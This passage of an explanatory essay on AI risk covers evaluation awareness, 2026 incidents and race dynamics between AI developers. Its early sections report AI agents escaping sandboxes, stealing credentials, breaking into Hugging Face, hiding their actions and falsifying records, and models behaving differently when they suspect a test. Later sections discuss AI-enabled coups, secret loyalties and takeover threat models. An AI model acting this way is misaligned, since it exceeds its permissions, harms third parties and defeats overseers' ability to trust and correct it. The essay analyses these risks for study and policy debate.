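A low average could hide frequent rule-breaking in the scenarios where the model did not suspect a test. Suppose, for illustration, that it suspected a test in all but 72 of those 1,800 scenarios, or 96% of them. If it broke the rules in half of the 72 and in only 20 of the other 1,728, the total would be 56 cases, or 3.1%. The published average is therefore compatible with a model that breaks the rules half the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, but it is equally compatible with one whose suspicions make no difference.

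Anthropic has published a second measure of awareness, from a separate audit of the models' behavior. Investigators examined each model's internal workings, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The table shows these results, collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), beside the sandbox figures.

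| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness of testing shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, yet one went outside the sandbox about six times as often as the other. So awareness alone probably does not explain the improvement, and some of it may well be real. But the two columns come from different tests, and a similar amount of awareness could affect two models differently. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect of awareness on Mythos 5.2's behavior.

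A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is real. In the four Claude incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but real companies bore the consequences. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

### How likely do experts think a takeover is?

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as "low". The rating was "very low" until September 2026, when the company raised it in the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, citing recent incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what remained.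 The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company's safety judgments, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk is still low. Neither rating is a probability, and both apply to present models, not a superintelligence.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The answers evidently depend a good deal on wording,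 and both are better read as "unlikely, but far from negligible" than as measurements. They are also three years old, so they don't reflect the 2026 incidents or the systems involved.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where she called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

### Did the agents want power?

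As far as the transcripts show, the agents' final aim was to pass a test. They gathered credentials, computing power and control over other machines, and some tried to hide what they had done. The theory of instrumental goals predicts roughly this behavior for almost any final aim.

The agents' treatment of Hugging Face supports this. The coordinating agent had hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the test targets, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no sign of a connection. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access, told the board, or waited for access to return. A group that valued control for its own sake would presumably have tried harder to keep it, although these agents may have had few options left.

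Anthropic came to a similar view of an early version of Mythos that had broken rules and concealed it. The company was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to do the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

These incidents are strong evidence of unintended conduct, in which AI systems knowingly went beyond their instructions, drew others in and falsified records. None of the incidents shows an aim to rule people that would outlast the task. An agent that wanted to rule might act just like one that wanted only to pass a test until the test ended, when only the first would have a reason to continue. Most of the agents at the center of the attack stopped running before that point. Even so, people could lose control of a system that wanted only to pass, if it kept breaking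 into whatever stood in its way and nobody could shut it out.

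## Could the first builder dominate everyone else?

An AI system that breaks into whatever stands in its way, or an obedient one whose owner wants to rule, is much more dangerous if nobody else has a system strong enough to stop it. How much harm either could do depends on how far ahead its builder is and whether a lead in AI gives anyone power over those behind.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dictate the future. A project with that lead might use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory.

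A singleton need not be a tyrant. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligence that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice it. Any of them could solve problems that independent countries struggle with, such as arms races. Some plans for building a benign AI first amount to hoping for a friendly singleton, since it could stop anyone from building a dangerous machine later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version in which the winner uses threats or military force to shut down every other AI program. In a gentler version, the winner shares the benefits of its machine and promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs, and those countries agree not to build their own machines. A rival would find it hard to tell in advance which version it would get.

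The first builder might also choose not to use such an advantage. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor stopped it from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to his chapter on the subject. One reason, which a commenter on the guide explains, is that a machine might be more willing to take risks. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even chances of world supremacy and destruction, but a machine with enough to gain might accept it.

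### What a lead of a few months is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months, a builder with a lead of *L* months is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A six-month lead therefore puts the builder ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month.

A builder can go from the first figure to the second just by being first. Suppose two builders are six months apart and both double their capability once a year. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over most of the research, and the leader's capability starts doubling every month. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has doubled its capability six times and is 64 times as capable as the follower. Bostrom likewise argued that a project that takes off shortly after the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

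The gap closes again if progress levels off, because the follower reaches the same plateau six months after the leader. So even an enormous lead may last only a few months, and the leader would have to act decisively in that time.

Recent leads have been about this long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. One possible measure for the doubling time is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which doubles about every four months according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).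 The table shows how large a lead in capability Epoch AI's gaps would give at that pace, a slower one and a faster one.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (smallest gap) | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months (average gap) | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months (largest gap) | 2.2 | 11 | 16,384 |

At the present pace, the average American lead means having models that can do tasks about three times as long. That doesn't make them three times as powerful militarily, and it is far from enough for world domination. The last column is the worrying one, but nobody has yet measured progress at that speed.

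Leads between companies are smaller and short-lived. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also mentions that Artificial Analysis had changed its index in the meantime, so some of the drop from 60 is probably due to the new tests.

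Other measures give different results. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But the two scores were 81.1 and 83.4, and models that both get most of the questions right can't score far apart on a test like this, even if they differ widely in other ways. Public tests may also understate the gap. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

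The kind of lead also matters. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a country's place on a general ranking matters much less than whether it can do some particular thing that its rival cannot counter. Kimi K3's hacking results, for example, are more informative about the risk of domination than its overall ranking. In the month it ranked third overall, British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

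All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. A developer that kept its best system for its own use could be further ahead than anyone outside knows. Nobody has established how large a lead would be decisive, or even comfortable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

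### Can the leader stay ahead?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that anyone will get a decisive advantage. They think people who favor racing tend to imagine a capability threshold that lets whoever reaches it dominate anyone below it, even a rival just one level down. They find it at least as plausible that dominance depends only on the size of the lead. A builder at level 30 might then dominate one at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29.

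They also give several reasons why it is hard to get far ahead. Following is easier than leading if each improvement takes more computing power than the last. A follower can also steal the leader's model or distill it, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. On a five-level scale of computer security, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only the top level would keep out a determined state. A thief that copies the leader's best model resets *L* in the formula to nearly zero if it has the chips and skill to use the model. Finally, a country that expects to fall under a rival's control has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers first.

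Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of this as conclusive. For example, AI might improve a company's defenses faster than it helps thieves. They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion would give the first builder a large lead anyway. They reply that such fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of the machine, in which case no human would have the advantage. This is a fair reply to a government hoping to win, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else, because the machine could then dominate.

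In an earlier guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt that the first builder could dominate. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them, so their inventors sell or lease them. A small group with better tools also still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The same reasoning gives a factor of 100 for a team with a $100 billion budget, and a seven-month lead would be enough to reach that if capability doubled about once a month.

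One commenter objected that a conqueror would have to overpower the world's armies but not outproduce its economy, since it could steal what it needed. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. Bostrom also expected that governments would consider taking over the projects involved if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. This ought to trouble people who hope that a careful company will win the race, because its government could take control of the machine it built.

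In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull decisively ahead without a sudden jump in progress. He was replying to people who expect AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. His claim is plausible if progress is gradual but fast. If AI made research 60 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 30 years of progress at the old pace, and an army with equipment 30 years out of date usually loses.

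### When is a technology a race?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, that being first to develop a technology usually doesn't bring lasting dominance. Electricity made Edison rich but did not give his descendants power over the world, and every developed country now has it. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since countries without one still had bombers that were only slightly worse. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, and it could steal the technology and catch up.

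Alexander makes an exception for a very fast intelligence explosion, which would be a race because a country six months behind could become hopelessly outclassed overnight. But then nobody would have time to correct the machine's faults at one level before it reached the next, and he expects the winner would almost certainly lose control of it. So the people most worried about losing the race should also be the most worried about alignment, and he complains that many of them dismiss it. He does allow that if some companies learned how to align AI and others did not care to, it would be better for the companies that had learned to win.

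The formula largely supports his argument. A two-year lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of only 4 if capability doubles every year, and by about 17 million if it doubles every month. But the formula allows for a middle case that he passes over. If capability doubled every month for half a year, the leader would end up far ahead of a rival six months behind, yet its engineers would have weeks rather than hours to examine each new version. Winning might then be both possible and worth something, although weeks may still not be enough time.

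How hard people race also depends on how big they believe the prize is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the winner's advantage as a number between 0 and 1, and find that countries can more easily settle on a pause when that number is lower.

### From better AI to a better army

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". A country that falls behind in one or two military technologies can make up for it in others, but superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers who could improve all military technologies at once. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors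 facing the Aztecs.

The comparison with the Spanish conquistadors is popular, and commenters on Grace's guide argued over it at length. A few hundred Spaniards twice brought down empires of millions, but they were helped by smallpox and by large numbers of local allies who wanted the ruling empire gone. Kokotajlo thought the role of local allies made the example more worrying, since an AI could also exploit human quarrels. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI skillfully advising one side.

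Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to the step from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organizations adopting those products. Adoption is slow. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however fast the models improve in the laboratory. Ding and Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, reach a similar conclusion about armies from the history of general-purpose technologies. Bauschard applies the point to drones, which Amodei gives as an example of how China could dominate democracies militarily if it led in AI. Even with a better model, a country would still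 need people to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units.

The Second World War shows roughly how fast factories can grow in an emergency. American plants built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling their output four times in four years. If weapons production doubles once a year, a builder with a six-month lead in production would make weapons only 1.4 times as fast as its rivals, even if its lead in software gave it a much larger advantage. Robots that build robots might expand production faster, but nobody knows by how much.

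Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden conquest by drones, but a much weaker one to a conquest that relies on hacking, deception or bribery. Adoption is slow mainly because many separate people each have to decide to change how they work. A developer that uses its own AI for its own research doesn't have to persuade any of them, so recursive self-improvement could run far ahead of the rest of the economy. An attacker doesn't need its victims to adopt anything either, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption can even prolong a lead, since a rival that steals a model still has to put it to use.

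### Nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker, so a decisive military advantage would have to remove that threat. Even if the attacker destroyed or intercepted 99% of a defender's 1,000 warheads, ten would get through, enough to kill millions of people.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could nonetheless weaken nuclear deterrence. It could help an attacker find the submarines and mobile missiles meant to survive a first strike, and fast autonomous weapons could knock out the command posts that would order retaliation. But the attacker could never rehearse against the real fleet. It would have to rely on its AI's prediction that the plan would work the first time, even though people could not be sure the AI was aligned.

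The Lowy Institute has published an argument that deterrence cannot stabilize such a race, because the winner's monopoly would last almost forever and be fatal for the loser. This seems to assume what it needs to prove, because the monopoly would be fatal to a nuclear power only if the winner could first disarm it.

A better reply is that deterrence covers only some of the ways to lose. A government can credibly threaten to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. It can't credibly threaten the same response to a rival's economy growing to ten times the size of its own, or to a rival's machines quietly buying up its companies and compromising its officials. A patient front-runner might never give other governments an occasion to retaliate.

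The most dangerous period may come before anyone has the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders who see a monopoly coming may attack to prevent it, and Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". If a rival did attack, deterrence would have failed because the rival expected the machine to succeed, even if it never would have.

### A coup without soldiers

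Someone who seizes power at home avoids most of these obstacles. They take over a state that already has an army, factories and perhaps nuclear warheads. They have to defeat only their fellow citizens, who have no nuclear deterrent. Some founders of today's AI companies have privately feared that a rival would use AI to become a dictator.

Until now, even the most ruthless ruler has needed many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Capek had already imagined such a replacement, with Robot infantry firing on a crowd in Madrid.

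Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which it could happen. In the first, a head of state or other leader replaces people with AI systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law. In the second, someone at an AI developer trains a secret loyalty into a model, which the government and the army then adopt. In the third, a small group has sole access to systems that are very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design, giving it the equivalent of a huge, expert staff that nobody else can match or even see.

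A coup requires a lead over other developers only if it depends on sole access to the most capable systems. A company whose models were no better than its competitors' could still supply the software for most of a country's drones, and a president could order loyal machines from a supplier with no lead at all. So the measured gaps between models are reassuring about conquest but are little help in judging the risk of a coup. The diffusion objection is more reassuring here, because an army must buy and deploy machines in large numbers before they can replace soldiers, which leaves time for precautions. Davidson and colleagues suggest training models to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

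It is uncertain how well the first of these would work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so although they recognized it as unethical. Developers could presumably train a military system to be more scrupulous. But a plotter who controlled the training could remove those scruples, whereas the plotters of 1991 had no way to retrain the KGB unit in an afternoon.

### Could such a regime last forever?

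Bad governments usually end, and Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists some of the reasons. Competitors overtake or invade a stagnant country, its people leave, foreign ideas get in, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. None of this can happen if there is only one government and nowhere else to go. Bostrom thought such a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology allowed it to stop every internal challenge. AI would make the surveillance easier, since machines could read and watch more than any secret police has the staff for. It might also solve the problem of succession, because machines could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

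Lock-in in this sense depends on how likely the regime is to fall in any given year. In an invented example, a dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If machines cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting almost 700 years. For the people living under it, that would not be much different from a permanent regime. For a regime to be permanent, its chance of falling would have to keep shrinking toward zero, and nobody has shown that machines could achieve this. Copies of the guardian system might gradually diverge, for example, or turn out to have had their own aims all along.

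Alexander doubts it would matter who ruled. A superintelligence providing for everyone would create so much wealth that how it was divided would hardly seem important. Rulers put people in camps because they fear revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of such a machine. He thinks most current leaders would let people enjoy themselves, but admits that this depends on the ruler not being a sadist.

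This may be too generous to the sort of person who would win. Someone who takes power by a coup is not a random draw from present leaders, and may care more about being obeyed than about any practical use of obedience. Even a kind ruler would have to watch everybody who might build a second machine. People could live very well under such a ruler, but they could not remove the ruler or change course if they came to want something else, so the machine would not be benign.

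## Why would rival builders take risks that none of them wants?

A builder that expects the winner of a race to dominate everyone has a reason to hurry. But if it hurries so much that it loses control of its machine, it suffers along with everybody else. Every builder might therefore prefer a slow, careful race to a fast, careless one, and they could still end up in the careless one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this could happen with a small mathematical model. (A journal published the paper in 2016, so later work usually gives that date.)

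In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its machine first. That machine works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

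A team gets 1 if it wins and its machine works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's machine works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A larger μ means that ability matters more compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is ten times the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams if μ is 0.1, but only a tenth of that gap if μ is 10.

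### Why cutting corners pays

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

If two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time and its machine works in 90% of those cases, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until their safety falls to 0.5. At that level, the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. Both would be better off if they returned to complete precautions together, but neither gains by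 becoming more careful alone. A safety of 0.5 for both teams is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own.

The general result takes only a few more steps. If all *n* teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning gives it *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cut therefore gains the team ε*es*/μ. It costs the team ε/*n*, because its machine is now slightly more likely to fail, which only matters if the team wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

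*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer a disaster caused by its own carelessness.

### What happens when teams know more

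Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1). Balancing gain against cost as before gives

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Weak teams are therefore the least careful.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team has to choose a safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then the same number. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%.

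The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all the capabilities that teams might have. The table shows what Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give for several cases.

| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
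| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In the third row, two teams that know nothing about capabilities both choose complete safety. If one of them learns that its capability is only 0.5 out of a possible 2, it also learns that its chance of winning is a quarter rather than a half. An extra risk of disaster now does it only half as much expected harm as before, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. Cutting safety still improves its chance of winning, so it cuts. Weak teams' cuts also bring their scores closer to those of stronger teams, and when scores are close together, a small cut lets a team overtake more rivals.

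Public knowledge adds a different danger, because two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful can see that they are closely matched. With two teams, μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1% if teams know only their own capability and about 10% if they also know each other's. In the first case, the winner is careless only if both teams are very weak, which has a probability of 4%. In the second, the teams only need to be close in capability, which has a probability of 19%.

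The last two rows show that openness can also help. If capabilities are public, the weaker team can see that it is behind and let the stronger one take its time. When teams know only their own capability, lower enmity reduces the risk from 67% to 56% and then to 39%, but does not eliminate it. As enmity approaches zero, the risk given by the formula approaches 33%, so teams that hardly mind losing would still run a one-in-three risk of disaster. Each team knows that weaker rivals are taking more risks than it is. If it became more careful, it would lose to some of them, and it would rather win than leave the machine to a less careful team. Every team therefore cuts enough safety precautions to stay ahead of less careful rivals. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a benign AI first, because the wish to keep AI away from careless people is enough to sustain a careless race.

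Adding competitors can also occasionally lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 and only private knowledge, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

### Does the best team always win?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

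1/(1 + exp(−*mk*))

The number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. At *m* = 0, every team is equally likely to win, so none has a reason to sacrifice safety. As *m* grows, the outcome approaches that of the original model, and for most settings the danger does too.

Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In one example with high enmity (*e* = 0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 ahead of its rival's wins about 65% of the time. When *m* is lower, a lead counts for less and public knowledge is safer. AI research seems likely to involve a good deal of luck while nobody knows which methods will work, and less once the remaining task is mainly to build a bigger version of something that already works.

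Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with rockets. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed him, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would presumably have slowed that race. But also in 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and the United States hurried because it now had accurate and very public evidence that its rival was slightly ahead. These cases show that both effects are possible, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model.

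Secrecy may also make it harder for rivals to hold back together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found this in a model where two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model is therefore not enough to conclude that AI companies should keep their progress secret. It more firmly supports the conclusion that a close race is dangerous when both sides know it is close.

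### What the model leaves out

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real developers, and modest changes in either can move the risk from zero to more than 50%.

The model also has each team choose only once, so teams cannot watch what the others do, respond to it or bargain. In some models with repeated moves, holding back is in a rival's own interest. The model assumes that teams know exactly how much safety a given delay adds, but real developers don't, and they may learn what precautions they need only as the work goes on. It also leaves out laws, customers and reputations, so carelessness harms a team only if it wins. A real company whose product fails can lose its customers long before anyone reaches superintelligence.

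Another assumption is that only the winner's machine can cause a disaster. This may make the race look safer than it is, because a losing team could cause one during its own tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both teams affect the risk, and found that this makes each team less careful when it knows neither team's capability. A team's precautions then protect everyone even if it loses, but it cannot count on its rival to be careful in return. In the first row of the table, if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the risk with no information rises from 50% to 75%.

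The treatment of enmity is also crude, because every team feels the same about every other and none thinks a rival's success worse than a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, an enmity of 1 is extreme, because a team would then consider a competitor's success as bad as everyone dying. A government that expected a rival to enslave its people might feel that way, but a company that expected only to lose its market should not. The rows with low enmity are therefore probably more relevant to companies, although the risk in those rows is still far from zero if capabilities are private.

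### Who joins the race, and why they stay in

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter. They treat the race as a contest in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets a prize. A team's chance of winning depends on its spending, its rival's spending, the quality of its technology and the difficulty of the problem. If teams want to maximize their chance of winning and need only break even on average, the most competitive team spends so much that weaker teams stay out, because they could not expect to cover their costs.

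Fewer teams usually mean less danger, but this result depends on the leader's goal. If the leader wants profit instead, it spends less, which can leave room for a weaker team. Naudé and Dimitri also find that adding a second prize, for useful AI that falls short of the main goal, makes teams spend more on research. The extra spending improves the research but also makes it more likely that someone builds the dominant machine.

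Naudé and Dimitri estimated that there were at most about half a dozen serious contenders, a number they considered small. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, six teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 face an 83% risk of disaster even if no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Naudé and Dimitri's contest model doesn't include a choice about safety, so it can be used to predict who will race but not how carefully.

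A firm might also enter a race that it expects to do more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part.

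Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and a disaster is a loss of 20 for everyone. Four firms are already racing, with a 40% risk of disaster, so a fifth that stays out expects to lose 8. If it joins on equal terms and raises the risk to 42%, its expected loss from disaster rises to 8.4, but it gains a one-in-five share of the 58% chance of success, worth 1.16. That reduces its overall expected loss to 7.24, so it joins. All five firms would be better off if none of them raced. A company head who calls AI dangerous while spending billions on it could therefore be sincere, although someone only pretending to worry could behave the same way.

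### When is recklessness worth it?

In the models so far, everyone calculates perfectly. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers in a simulated population instead race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. A safe developer takes one step per round, while an unsafe one takes more, for example 1.5, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings.

If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its earnings only if it avoids a setback. When the prize is close and large, universal risk-taking is better for them than universal caution only if the probability of a setback is below 33%. But an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behavior spreads as long as that probability is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up taking risks that leave them worse off. This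 range widens as more teams join.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain developers only inside that range. They also find that a distant prize makes caution more common, because the steady income from each round then matters more than winning. Below 33%, in their view, rules that slow developers down would do harm. That may be good advice about risks to the developers themselves. But Han and colleagues count only the racers' benefits, in which people outside the race have no share. Nobody should accept a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe for everyone to get the prize sooner, even though the same chance of failure is an ordinary business risk for a start-up.

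### People in a laboratory race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of this game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

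Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Yet people still chose UNSAFE 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

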